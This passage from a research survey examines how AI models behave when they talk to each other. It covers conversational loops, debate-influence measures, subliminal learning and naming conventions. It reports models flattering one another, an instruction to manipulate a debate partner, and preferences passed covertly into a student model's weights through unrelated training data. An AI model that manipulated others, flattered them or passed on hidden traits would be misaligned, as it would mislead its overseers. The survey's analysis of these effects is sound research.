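The same post contrasts this with a conversation between two copies of Sonnet 4.5. Their system prompt said they were talking to another AI and could discuss whatever they found interesting, and the first message was a single dot. For seven messages they examined their own uncertainty in the usual way. In the eighth, one copy wrote that there was "something almost too comfortable about it" and proposed a story about two beings on a forum outside time. They wrote the story over the next six messages, then thanked each other and ended up exchanging dots.

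The experimenter regenerated the eighth message to see whether this was a fluke. With extended reasoning on, which lets a model write private notes before replying, both new attempts also turned to a shared creative project. With reasoning off, two of three did so, after a longer delay. In the third, the copies escalated until they declared that they had been conscious together. The experimenter concluded that reasoning amplifies the habit. The longer delays support this, but the single failure is weak evidence. Even if reasoning had no effect, one failure in six attempts, including the original, would have a 50% chance of falling among the three without reasoning.

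After readers asked for controls, the experimenter put other models into the conversation. The table shows one run of each.

| Pair | Point of entry | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 | Message 8 | Kimi called for a change at once; they ended by trading palindromes |
| Two copies of Kimi K2 | Message 8 | The style changed, then settled into poetry |
| GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 | Message 8 | GPT-4o carried on; Sonnet proposed a change at message 11 |
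| Two copies of GPT-4o | Message 8 | They carried on, closing each message with almost the same remark |
| Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 | Near the start | They invented voices with labels, then drifted into poetry |

Kimi's reply in the first row suggests that the conversation itself partly caused the break. The transcript supports this, since Sonnet's first real message offered storytelling and world-building among its suggestions, and the next one mentioned "a world to build". All the attempts that began at message eight had those suggestions in their history. Yet GPT-4o read the same history and carried on as before, while Sonnet 4.5 soon interrupted it, so Sonnet's own tendencies seem to matter too.

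The two runs with Kimi show that a partner can easily override the habit. Kimi kept introducing rules. It said it would speak only in questions, then only in negations, and later it required each sentence to end in a word about seeing. Sonnet complied every time and never called a halt, even when the exchange had shrunk to "noon", "civic" and "radar". Perhaps each new rule made the conversation seem new even though its general direction stayed the same.

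Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 also had different partners and different openings, so generation was not the only difference between them. There was no control with Sonnet 4 in Sonnet 4.5's place at message eight, so the contrast between the generations is suggestive at best.

### Where the habit may come from

Anthropic is unlikely to have deliberately trained Sonnet 4.5 to change the subject, because most users would not want an assistant to do this. Someone working through algebra problems, for example, does not want the model to suggest a story about algebra instead. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* considers several ways the tendency could have arisen by accident.

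One possible explanation is Anthropic's training against sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Two models that keep affirming each other may look sycophantic enough to trigger a change of tone. But the private notes that the experimenter saved don't mention excessive agreement. They describe the topic as nearly exhausted, and one mentions wanting to avoid "continuing the same meta-loop". The new proposals are also as friendly as the earlier messages.

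The experimenter was more intrigued by the idea that the habit might come from training on long practical tasks. A model fixing a bug has to notice when an approach is failing and try another. Earlier Claude models playing Pokémon often got stuck because they repeated moves that did not work. The timing fits this explanation, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* presents the model mainly as a coder and a basis for agents, which carry out such tasks. Readers also suggested that Sonnet 4.5 may have learned to save space in its limited conversation history, or that Anthropic may have trained it in conversations with other AIs.

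Of these explanations, training on practical tasks seems the most plausible, but only because it fits the notes and the timing. Nobody has tested it. It would also account for Sonnet's failures to stop, since a programmer who abandons one fix usually has another to try, while two models without a task may have nothing to switch to. Sonnet 4.5 also noticed the loop with Grok, but it proposed an ending instead of a new subject, and the relay did not allow one to end the conversation. A researcher could test the idea by giving the same half-finished conversations to versions of one model from before and after its training on such tasks.

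### Two models without assistant training

All these models had learned to act as assistants, so their politeness might be trapping them. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* by pairing two base models, which have learned to continue text but not to play a helpful character. The models were Mistral Nemo Base, with 12 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 2, with 13 billion.

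The researchers used no system prompt and no user or assistant slots. Mistral continued a seed sentence, Llama continued Mistral's text, and the two kept alternating. Each output was at most 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each model saw only its partner's latest output. The 50 seeds came from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and a list written by GPT-4o, with ten from each. Maiti and colleagues count one message from each model as a turn, so their 25 turns are 50 messages.

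On manual inspection, 35 of the 50 conversations had become repetitive by the end. One began with the atmosphere of railway stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and then became a list of places, starting with "I like to go to the local bank" and continuing with the car-parts shop, the bookshop and the cinema. Repetition began at widely varying points and usually continued once it started. Some of the other 15 conversations moved far from the seed, occasionally jumping to computer code or columns of numbers.

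The researchers also used embeddings to measure the distance in meaning between consecutive outputs. In most of the conversations that collapsed, this distance dropped sharply and stayed low. The researchers set the cutoffs for automatic detection by comparing them with their own manual labels, so automatic detection is not an independent check on the count of 35.

A small constant risk would be enough to produce a figure like this. If a conversation has a chance $p$ of entering a permanent loop in each of the 25 turns, then

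$$1-(1-p)^{25}=0.7,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.047$, or about one chance in 21 per turn. Real conversations need not have a constant risk, but the calculation shows that a pair can seem fine for a long time and still be likely to collapse.

Looping therefore does not need a trained persona or two copies of the same model. The persona seems to matter more for what the loop contains. The raw models listed errands, whereas assistants tend to repeat thanks, offers and farewells. The study cannot show whether assistant training makes loops more or less common, because it did not test an assistant version of either model. Its setup also made repetition unusually easy, because each model saw only the last 50 tokens and could not detect that the conversation had been repeating for ten turns. The chat models received the whole history. Both raw models were also small and old by current standards,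 and Maiti and colleagues note that a longer output limit might change the pattern.

### Do models revert to raw text prediction?

The February survey proposed that attractor states appear when a strange conversation undoes the effects of a model's assistant training, so that it reverts to raw text prediction. This would be a larger change than the drift that Lu and colleagues measured, in which a model moves away from the assistant character but may take up another. If the proposal is right, loops should resemble the output of a model without assistant training, and further assistant training should make them rarer or slower to appear.

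The researchers tested this on OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at different points in training. OLMo first learns to continue text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Next, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and finally from rewards for answers that pass a check (reinforcement learning). The table describes the self-play of the 32-billion-weight checkpoints. Its last column gives compression ratios that the reader calculated for the reasoning version's files.

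| Stage | Self-play | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, step 1,000 | Repeated safety guidelines with ever longer strings of postscripts | 17–54 |
| Imitation, step 6,000 | Exact repetition of whole paragraphs from every seed | 23–40 |
| Preference training | More varied, with no clear attractor | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | Science at first; calm, meditative phrases in four of five conversations by step 2,300 | 15–17 |

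The drop after the imitation stage supports part of the theory. In files from an older OLMo 2 model, the ratio fell in the same order, from 20 after imitation to 17 after preference training and 15 for the finished model. The survey's author also thought the earliest checkpoints looked most like a raw model, because they repeated short strings while later ones repeated coherent paragraphs. I would not put much weight on that trend.

 

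Four files from the step-1,000 checkpoint alone span the whole range from 17 to 54, so differences between checkpoints within the imitation stage could easily be noise.

The content of the loops fits the theory poorly. In the version of OLMo tuned for ordinary chat, copies from the imitation stage got stuck between turns 2 and 11, repeating lines such as "As an AI, I don't have personal desires" word for word. A raw model is unlikely to write that. The copies had just learned these lines from the example answers, so the assistant training was still shaping their output as the conversation collapsed. The results from reinforcement learning also fit the theory poorly, because early checkpoints discussed gene editing and the glow of the vampire squid, and further training replaced this with messages like "I listen. I wait. I am."

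A weaker version of the theory may still hold, in which repetition is a general weakness of text predictors that later training can suppress or redirect without removing. That would fit both the errands of Mistral and Llama and the distinct endings of GPT-5.2, Grok and Claude. Those endings are hard to explain if all three models revert to predicting similar web text. The finished OLMo models had no single characteristic ending. They covered varied subjects and sometimes exchanged farewells that changed wording every turn but never ended.

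The OLMo runs also lack the most useful baseline, the raw model, because the earliest checkpoint had already had 1,000 steps of imitation training. Running the raw model in the same relay would show whether its loops resemble those of the finished model.

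## A debate experiment that measured which model changes the other

The synchroil conversation did not show whether Claude or Grok shaped it more. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran many debates and proposed ways to measure such influence. They first recorded how each model behaved when it debated a copy of itself. Then they paired it with a different model and measured how far its behaviour moved from that baseline towards its partner's.

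### The debates

The mixed debates involved seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, Google's Gemini Flash Lite, xAI's Grok 4.1, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron. Claude Opus debated only against itself. The 20 topics ranged from the death penalty and medical aid in dying to school uniforms, zoos and New Year's resolutions.

The system prompts placed both models in "a vibrant online discussion forum", asked for well-reasoned opinions, and gave each model a side. In the debate on tuition-free college, the supporter's prompt said free college could reduce student debt, and the opponent's said it would waste public money. Both prompts described the view as one the model held "intrinsically". A neutral opening message raised the topic, and the models debated for 20 turns. In self-play, two copies of one model took opposite sides.

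Ko and Geiping report 17 mixed pairings. The pairing of Qwen and Grok appears twice, once in each order, so the experiment covers 16 of the 21 possible pairs. The five missing pairs all involve GPT-4.1 nano, whose only partner was GPT-4o mini.

### From replies to points

An embedding model turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers. Two numbers can give a point on a map, and 384 numbers give a point in a space with 384 dimensions, where distance works the same way. The embedding model has learned to put texts with similar meanings close together. An example in Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, the documentation for a library of such models, compares three sentences with the question "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" A sentence about the reddish colour of Mars has a similarity of 0.61 to the question, one about the size of Jupiter 0.44, and one about photosynthesis 0.19.

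The Jupiter sentence scores well because it is about planets, even though it does not answer the question. Closeness therefore reflects shared subject and wording more than agreement, so two replies that take opposite sides can be close together. Ko and Geiping centred the points by topic, which removes what texts on the same topic have in common. The remaining differences should reflect how a model argues more than whether it is discussing zoos or taxes.

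According to Ko and Geiping, the positions models reach by the end of self-play debates (their endpoints) form regions that depend on the model more than the topic. One piece of evidence is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping the endpoints by model gave 0.066, and grouping them by topic gave −0.032. The difference is probably not due to chance, but 0.066 is low, so the regions must overlap heavily.

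A second test seems to show that every model has its own separate region, but it could not have come out any other way. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and treats a result above 1 as separation. For endpoints $p$ of one model and $q$ of another, where $\mu$ is the centre of the $q$ points and $W$ is their spread,

$$\text{mean}\,\lVert p-q\rVert^2 = \text{mean}\,\lVert p-\mu\rVert^2 + W.$$

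Dividing by $W$ gives 1 plus a non-negative number. Without the 1, the score falls below 1 for four of the eight models (Grok, Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Opus). For each of these four, Gemini's endpoints were on average closer to the centre of the model's region than the model's own endpoints were.

A strict attractor state should also draw conversations together. Debates on different topics ended closer together than they began for Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Qwen, but further apart for the other five models. So "attractor" here means a broad, recognisable manner rather than a single endpoint.

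In the transcripts, two copies of Haiku discussing New Year's resolutions began by separating problems that each thought the other had confused, and later stopped to comment on the pattern of their conversation. Copies of Claude Opus drifted into symbolic messages such as "Stillness shared" and "Here." Copies of Nemotron, on violent video games, repeated slogans word for word, and copies of GPT-4o mini praised each other's commitment. Evidently, models assigned a side in a policy debate can still end their conversations the way they do when they have no task.

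### Four measures of influence

For one topic, let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the self-play endpoints of models A and B, and let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be their endpoints after debating each other. Pair contraction is the proportion by which the distance between the two models shrinks:

$$C = 1-\frac{\lVert m_A-m_B\rVert}{\lVert s_A-s_B\rVert}.$$

It is 0 if the models end up as far apart as in self-play, 1 if they meet, and negative if they move apart.

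Contraction does not show which model moved. For that, Ko and Geiping draw a line from A's self-play endpoint to B's and measure how far A travelled along it. This is A's partnerward pull:

$$\alpha_A=\frac{(m_A-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}.$$

A pull of 0 means A made no progress towards B's usual endpoint, and a pull of 1 means it went the whole way. B's dominance over A is the difference between the two pulls, $\alpha_A-\alpha_B$, which is positive when A moved further towards B than B moved towards A.

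A model can also move sideways, in a direction that leads neither towards nor away from its partner. Off-axis drift measures this movement in units of the distance between the self-play endpoints:

$$\delta_A=\frac{\lVert (m_A-s_A)-\alpha_A(s_B-s_A)\rVert}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert}.$$

An invented two-dimensional example shows how the measures relate. Suppose A's self-play endpoint is (0, 0) and B's is (10, 0). After debating each other, A ends at (3, 8) and B at (9, 6).

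A moved 3 of the 10 units towards B, so its pull is 0.3. B moved 1 unit towards A, so its pull is 0.1, and B dominates A by 0.2. A also moved 8 units sideways and B moved 6, so their off-axis drifts are 0.8 and 0.6. The distance between them is now $\sqrt{6^2+2^2}\approx 6.3$ instead of 10, a contraction of about 37%. Both models moved much further sideways than towards each other, but they ended up closer together because they drifted in the same direction.

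### Which models moved

Contraction averaged 23.6% over the 17 pairings. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68% of the distance between them, while Grok and Gemini ended about as far apart as in self-play (−1.3%). The 95% confidence interval for contraction includes zero in four pairings, all involving Grok or Nemotron.

The table gives each model's average over its debates. The last column is the off-axis drift that Ko and Geiping would expect from ordinary variation between topics.

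| Model | Partnerward pull (95% interval) | Off-axis drift | Expected drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 (0.586–0.742) | 0.788 | 0.950 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 (0.554–0.623) | 0.871 | 0.866 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.540 (0.491–0.586) | 0.869 | 0.679 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 (0.484–0.551) | 0.888 | 0.876 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 (0.402–0.483) | 0.773 | 0.650 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 (0.326–0.388) | 0.773 | 0.667 |
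| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 (0.235–0.298) | 0.734 | 0.748 |

GPT-4.1 nano changed the most, but only in debates with GPT-4o mini, another small model from the same developer. Its score may reflect that pairing more than GPT-4.1 nano itself.

Haiku, which debated five partners, moved the least. It dominated Nemotron by 0.538, GPT-4o mini by 0.507, Gemini by 0.484 and Grok by 0.263. Its lead over Qwen was only 0.042, with an interval from −0.089 to 0.180, so the two are better described as tied, although Ko and Geiping write that Haiku dominated every partner.

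The dominance scores are also consistent with one another. Six of the models all debated one another, and the direction of dominance in all 15 pairs fits a single ranking: Haiku, Qwen, GPT-4o mini, Gemini, Grok, Nemotron. If a coin toss had decided each pair, a ranking without contradictions would appear only about 2% of the time. The two sets of results for Qwen and Grok are also close, with Qwen ahead by 0.227 in one and 0.264 in the other. Four of the 15 leads are too small to distinguish from zero, so neighbours in the ranking could easily swap places.

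### Movement without influence

Every model drifted further sideways than it moved towards its partner. This is weaker evidence against the idea that partners pull each other than it may seem, because only one direction in the space leads to the partner, while 383 independent directions lead elsewhere.

Ko and Geiping estimated how far each model would drift sideways without a different partner by replacing its mixed-play endpoint with its self-play endpoint from another topic. The average drift was 0.752 with this replacement, compared with 0.817 in the real debates. The difference is statistically clear but small, and it comes from Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Qwen. Grok, Nemotron and Haiku drifted about as far as they would have anyway.

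Partnerward pull needs a similar baseline, because it can be positive without any influence. Suppose that A's debates usually end at (0, 0), but the self-play debate used for comparison happened to end at (0, 5). A then debates B, whose self-play endpoint is (10, 0), and ends at its usual (0, 0), unaffected by B. The formula gives a pull of 0.2. It would also give 0.2 if A's self-play debate had ended at (0, −5), so averaging over more topics would not remove the error. The error arises because the formula measures both A's movement and the direction to B from the same self-play endpoint, so a chance shift in that endpoint changes both.

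If the models did not differ and had no effect on each other, every endpoint would be a random draw from the same distribution. In a space with many dimensions, the average pull would be about 0.5 and the average off-axis drift about 0.87. The debates gave an average pull a little under 0.5 and an average drift of 0.82. Random variation would also produce the result that Ko and Geiping emphasise, that nearly all mixed-play endpoints fall part of the way towards the partner's self-play endpoint.

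Dominance is more reliable because it subtracts one pull from the other, which cancels much of the error. The remaining error should make the more variable model look easier to move. Haiku's self-play endpoints had about four times the spread of Gemini's across topics, so this error would probably have made Haiku look easier to move. Instead, Gemini looked much easier to move in the debates, which makes Haiku's dominance over Gemini one of the more convincing results. A second batch of self-play debates, analysed as if they were mixed-play, would show how much pull appears without a different partner.

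Contraction can also reflect shared content, because the two mixed-play endpoints come from the same conversation while the two self-play endpoints come from separate ones. If a debate about banning phones in schools turns to emergency calls, both models' last replies will probably mention emergencies, which brings the endpoints closer together. The debates moved steadily away from their opening topics, so each one developed more content of its own. A researcher could separate shared content from shared manner by comparing A's endpoint from one debate with B's endpoint from a repeat of that debate.

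The results also depend heavily on the order of averaging. Ko and Geiping compared endpoints on each topic and then averaged the results. When they averaged the endpoints first, mean contraction rose from 23.6% to 44.0%, and the sign of dominance changed in 7 of the 17 pairings. They prefer to compare topic by topic because averaging endpoints first can hide differences between topics. That is reasonable, but averaging first also reduces the chance variation that inflates pull, so neither method is clearly right. The confidence intervals reflect variation between topics but not this choice of method, so the ranking of models is less secure than its consistency suggests.

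The choice of embedding matters less. Ko and Geiping repeated the contraction analysis with a second model, all-mpnet-base-v2, which uses 768 numbers per text. Mean contraction over the 17 pairings was about 26.5%, and the same two pairs contracted the most. Grok and Gemini now moved apart by 13%, with an interval that excludes zero. According to Hugging Face's *all mpnet base v2*, the second model cuts off text after 384 word pieces by default, so the analysis may have left out the ends of long replies. The check covers only contraction, so it does not show whether Haiku would still dominate under the second embedding.

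### Comments and compliments

Coordinates cannot tell a reader what one model picked up from another. For that, Ko and Geiping had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score every message for traits such as agreement, flattery and hedging. They defined a model's influence on a partner as

$$\text{transfer} = \text{partner's score in mixed-play} - \text{partner's score in self-play}.$$

Haiku stood out most for commenting on the conversation itself, which took up about a third of its messages by the judge's estimate. The share was between 5% and 12% for the other models that Ko and Geiping scored for influence, but it rose by 15 percentage points on average when those models debated Haiku. In Anthropic's rerun of its self-play test, the conversation itself was also the most common topic between two copies of Haiku 4.5, which supports the idea that the model is disposed to this kind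 of commentary.

In one debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked Gemini whether they had "stress-tested this consensus" or were just reinforcing it. Gemini called this "a critical metacognitive insight" and thanked Haiku for it. Gemini also agreed when Haiku later described a cycle in which Gemini took a position, Haiku complicated it, and Gemini incorporated the complication at a more abstract level.

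Ko and Geiping interpret the exchange as a trait passing from Haiku to Gemini. Gemini did begin to discuss the conversation, but answering a question about a conversation requires commenting on it. Gemini also kept its own habit of giving praise throughout, even in response to each of Haiku's criticisms. A stronger test would be to replace Haiku with another model halfway through and check whether Gemini kept commenting on the conversation without being asked.

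Gemini, Qwen and GPT-4o mini flattered the most and also induced the most flattery in their partners, raising their partners' flattery scores by 0.116, 0.097 and 0.080 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ko and Geiping's main example is a debate about school uniforms, in which Gemini and GPT-4o mini went from mild agreement to calling each other inspiring. Ko and Geiping label this as flattery induced by Gemini, but GPT-4o mini's own flattery score was almost identical to Gemini's (0.516 against 0.518), so the two would probably have ended up flattering each other whichever one started.

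Influence could also make a partner less agreeable. Debating Grok lowered a partner's agreement by 0.278 on a scale from −1 to 1, and debating Nemotron made partners more assertive. By contrast, average agreement across all debates rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last, and rebuttals became much rarer.

The judge is a fairly small model, and it may classify flattery differently from a human reader. Some of the habits that spread from Haiku are easier to check. Its partners used more bold type, referred more often to being an AI and talked more about ending the conversation, even when they rarely did these things in self-play. Bold type may be the clearest evidence of imitation in the study, because it can be counted without judgement and models can answer Haiku's questions without using it.

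How much a model imitates its partner can depend on their relative status as well as on the partner's identity. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) gave models roles of different status, such as a school principal and a teacher, and tracked eight markers of style, including how often each speaker used pronouns. In all but the GPT models, both speakers adapted strongly to each other. For most models, how much they adapted also depended on status, and this difference lasted through the conversation. Ko and Geiping's debaters were equals on a forum, so Haiku might have less influence if it played a junior employee talking to its manager.

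### Changing sides

Ko and Geiping also measured whether the models changed their positions. After every turn, each model rated six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the whole conversation in its history. In a second version, the models rated how correct each statement was, regardless of their own views, and the results were very similar.

Gemini, Qwen and the GPT models tended to move towards neutral from either side, but there was no general movement towards compromise. Some GPT opposers became more supportive of what they were assigned to oppose, and Grok remained strongly supportive throughout. In a separate test without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support, with Grok above the midpoint and Haiku below it.

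Grok's persistence is therefore hard to interpret. A model that already leans towards support can stay supportive without resisting its partner. Grok's pull of 0.517 also shows that its text shifted substantially. Ko and Geiping note that Grok's replies could become more like its partner's while the two still disagreed, which is possible because an embedding captures subject and style as well as opinion.

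A newer experiment shows how easily a model's own leanings can be mistaken for its partner's influence. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) ran 480 debates of 20 rounds between GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in every combination, on whether human activity or natural processes are the main cause of climate change. One model, the discussant, had no assigned view, while the other, the opponent, had to argue for human causes, argue for natural causes or stay neutral. Both rated their position from 0 to 6, where 6 meant full support for human causes.

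| Discussant | Opponent | Discussant's shift | Opponent's shift | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | −0.11 | +1.23 | −1.26 |
| Gemini | Gemini | −0.63 | +0.07 | −0.25 |
| Luna | Gemini | +0.03 | −0.79 | +0.83 |
| Gemini | Luna | −0.93 | +1.16 | +0.70 |

Copies of Luna moved much closer together, while both mixed pairings moved apart. Copies of Gemini moved slightly closer, but this could be chance. These results might seem to show that models persuade copies of themselves more readily than they persuade other models.

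The individual shifts suggest a simpler explanation. As the opponent, Luna moved towards human causes by about the same amount whether its partner was another Luna or Gemini. Without an assigned view, Luna began at 5.91 out of 6, so it was probably abandoning its assigned position and returning to its own. The other Luna already held that view, so the gap between them closed. Gemini moved away from human causes as the discussant in both pairings, so the gap widened when its partner was Luna. As the opponent, though, Gemini does seem to have responded to its partner, since its score barely moved against another Gemini but fell by 0.79 against Luna.

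An additional instruction to manipulate the partner made no consistent difference. Siahkamari and colleagues also compared the ratings with what the models did in the debate, where they had to accept, reject or ignore each argument. Discussants accepted 90% of the arguments they received. The researchers used these choices to track each model's position, but the result matched the model's own rating only about a third of the time. Agreement in a debate therefore appears to be a poor sign that a model's stated position has changed. The experiment covers only one topic, and the scientific evidence on it supports one side. Luna might be easier to move on a question that science doesn't settle as clearly, such as school uniforms.

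Most of Ko and Geiping's mixed debates also used models from the smaller, cheaper end of each developer's range. Larger or newer models may stick to an assigned side better, or imitate their partners less. Claude Opus appeared only once, in self-play, which isn't enough to tell which of these is true.

### Influence that reaches the weights

None of these debates changed a model's weights. Gemini commented more on the conversation because Haiku's messages were in its history, and a new instance of Gemini would start without them. Written notes or a shared memory could carry ideas into later conversations without changing the weights, which is one way a false belief can spread through a group of agents.

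Subliminal learning does change the weights. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical case. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a "student" model on the numbers. Although the numbers never mention cats, the student may afterwards name the cat as its favourite animal and answer "Purrfect!" The two models do not hold a conversation, and the student's preference persists without the teacher.

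The effect appears most reliably when both models derive from the same one, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the two must share their initial weights, the random values from which training begins. On this account, a teacher's love of cats shifts the numbers it generates in a way that depends on its weights, so only a student with similar weights can acquire the love of cats from those numbers.

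Later experiments contradict the strict version of this claim. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) worked mainly with small models that had no assistant training. They found transfer between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures, though it was usually far weaker. In the Pythia family, when teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any control student did. Among those students, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students did so, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

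Those figures are for students trained on the teacher's numbers. Tang and colleagues also had students write ordinary text and learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token. With this method, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. The teacher's probabilities contain much more information than its finished text, including how likely it was to write "bear" at each point. Removing animal names from the training signal sharply reduced the effect. A shared base model therefore seems to matter most when the student sees only what the teacher wrote.

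Tang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in subliminal learning. Swapping teacher and student could greatly change how much of the preference passed between them, and some versions of a model taught well but learned poorly. This resembles Haiku's dominance over Gemini, but there is no evidence that the two have a common cause, so a model that keeps its position in a debate could still readily pick up another model's preferences through subliminal learning.

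The two kinds of influence could combine if a developer trained a model on transcripts of such debates. The model might learn to comment on conversations because Haiku and its partners do so throughout the text. The developer could filter out those comments, but subliminal learning makes it harder to be sure that filtering would be enough, especially if the new model shared a base model with one of the debaters.

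## How groups of models settle on shared names

The debates and free conversations involved two models at a time, talking about subjects on which each had plenty to say. Larger groups are simpler to study if the models have no subject to discuss and each says only one arbitrary word. Researchers can then count the words instead of using embeddings or a judge to work out which models have changed position. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) used this approach to test whether a group of models will agree on a name without being told to.

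### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how people agree on a name for something without anyone in charge. In each round of this version, the software picks two agents at random from a group of 24. Each chooses a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't.

Each agent is an instance of a model with a record of both players' choices and points from its own last five games. The prompt describes a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2, and the agent picks a value for Player 1. Because the prompt doesn't mention a group or a change of partner, the agent has a reason to match its partner but no reason to match the other 22 agents. The software shuffles the list of names for every agent in every game, so agents can't agree just by taking the first name.

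Flint Ashery and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three 70-billion-parameter models from Meta: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Groups made up of copies of any one model settled on a single name, and all but the Llama 2 groups had done so by round 15. Each round is a batch of games, and larger groups play more games per round. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents took about as many rounds as smaller ones. Groups that could choose any letter of the alphabet also agreed, but they always chose A. Most Llama 3 agents preferred A before playing any games, so this agreement came more from copies of one model making the same choice than from a convention forming.

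### Four agents and two names

With only two names, Q and M, we can follow how a group reaches agreement. Llama 3.1 picks either name about equally often in its first game. After a match it almost always repeats the name, and after a mismatch it almost always switches to its partner's. The table shows an invented run with four such agents.

| Round | One pair | The other pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1: Q, agent 2: M | Agent 3: Q, agent 4: M |
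| 2 | Agent 1: M, agent 4: Q | Agent 2: Q, agent 3: M |
| 3 | Agent 1: M, agent 2: M | Agent 3: Q, agent 4: M |
| 4 | Agent 1: M, agent 3: M | Agent 2: M, agent 4: Q |
| 5 | Agent 1: M, agent 4: M | Agent 2: M, agent 3: M |

By round 5 everyone says M, although no agent ever saw more than its own games.

The group settles on M because two agents break the rule of switching after a mismatch. Agent 1 keeps M in round 3, and agent 2 keeps it in round 5. When one agent says Q, the other says M and both switch, they swap names, so the number of Qs in the group stays the same. If every agent had always followed the rule, the group would have stayed at two Qs and two Ms forever.

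Llama 3.1 breaks the rule more often to stay with M than to stay with Q. Given agent 1's record (it said Q and heard M, then said M and heard Q), the model stayed with M 55% of the time. When Q and M were swapped in that record, it stayed with Q only 15% of the time. Each exception in favour of M makes M a little more common, so agents match on it more often and then repeat it.

### A preference that a first choice does not reveal

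The next table gives the results for Q and M. The last two columns show how many agents it took to overturn an agreed name.

| Model | First choices for M | Groups that settled on M | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None needed |
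| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

None of the first choices differs reliably from an even split, yet the Llama groups nearly always settled on M, a pattern that Flint Ashery and colleagues call collective bias. The evidence for it in Claude is weak for this pair of names, since unbiased groups would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The bias also depends on the names. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24. Assistant training does not seem to be the cause, because a version of Llama 3.1 without it developed a preference by its second game.

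The claim that single agents have no bias holds only for agents with an empty record. One instance of Llama 3.1 already leans towards M when it is given particular records, so a researcher could find the preference without running a group. Interaction in a group produces the sequence of records that brings the preference out. The original team later took a similar approach in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible record, then used those probabilities to simulate whole groups. The simulations closely matched groups of real instances.

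To test how firmly a group held to its name, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's record with that name and then added agents scripted to always say the other one. In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% could change the group's choice. Claude groups required 21% for either name, while Llama groups ranged from 2% for one name to 67%, a majority, for another. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any scripted agents. These thresholds are rough because most are based on ten runs of at most 30 rounds, and a smaller minority might succeed with more rounds.

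### Why larger groups are more predictable

Agents do not need rewards to agree on a name. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) left rewards out of the prompt, and groups of GPT-4o agents still converged. Tanaka argues that this happens because even an undecided agent must say one word. When an agent evenly split between "dog" and "cat" says "cat", the listener treats this as evidence and becomes more likely to say "cat" to someone else. If the agent could report that it was evenly split, an evenly split listener would stay that way.

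Tanaka measures agreement by averaging the agents' probabilities for each label and adding up the squares. With $K$ labels this gives $1/K$ for an even split and 1 for full agreement. Starting from an even split, one message raises agreement on average by

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $\alpha$ is how far a listener moves towards what it hears. The increase is always positive, so chance alone is enough to break the tie. It is also much smaller in a large group, which gives a slight preference time to take effect. Groups of eight GPT-4o agents sometimes chose "dog" and sometimes "cat", but groups of 800 consistently chose "cat".

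Flint and colleagues found the same pattern with pairs of words such as "her" and "his". Above a certain size, all groups of the same model that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and word pair, and around 10,000 simulated agents for another. Groups of Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although the models' first choices were nearly identical.

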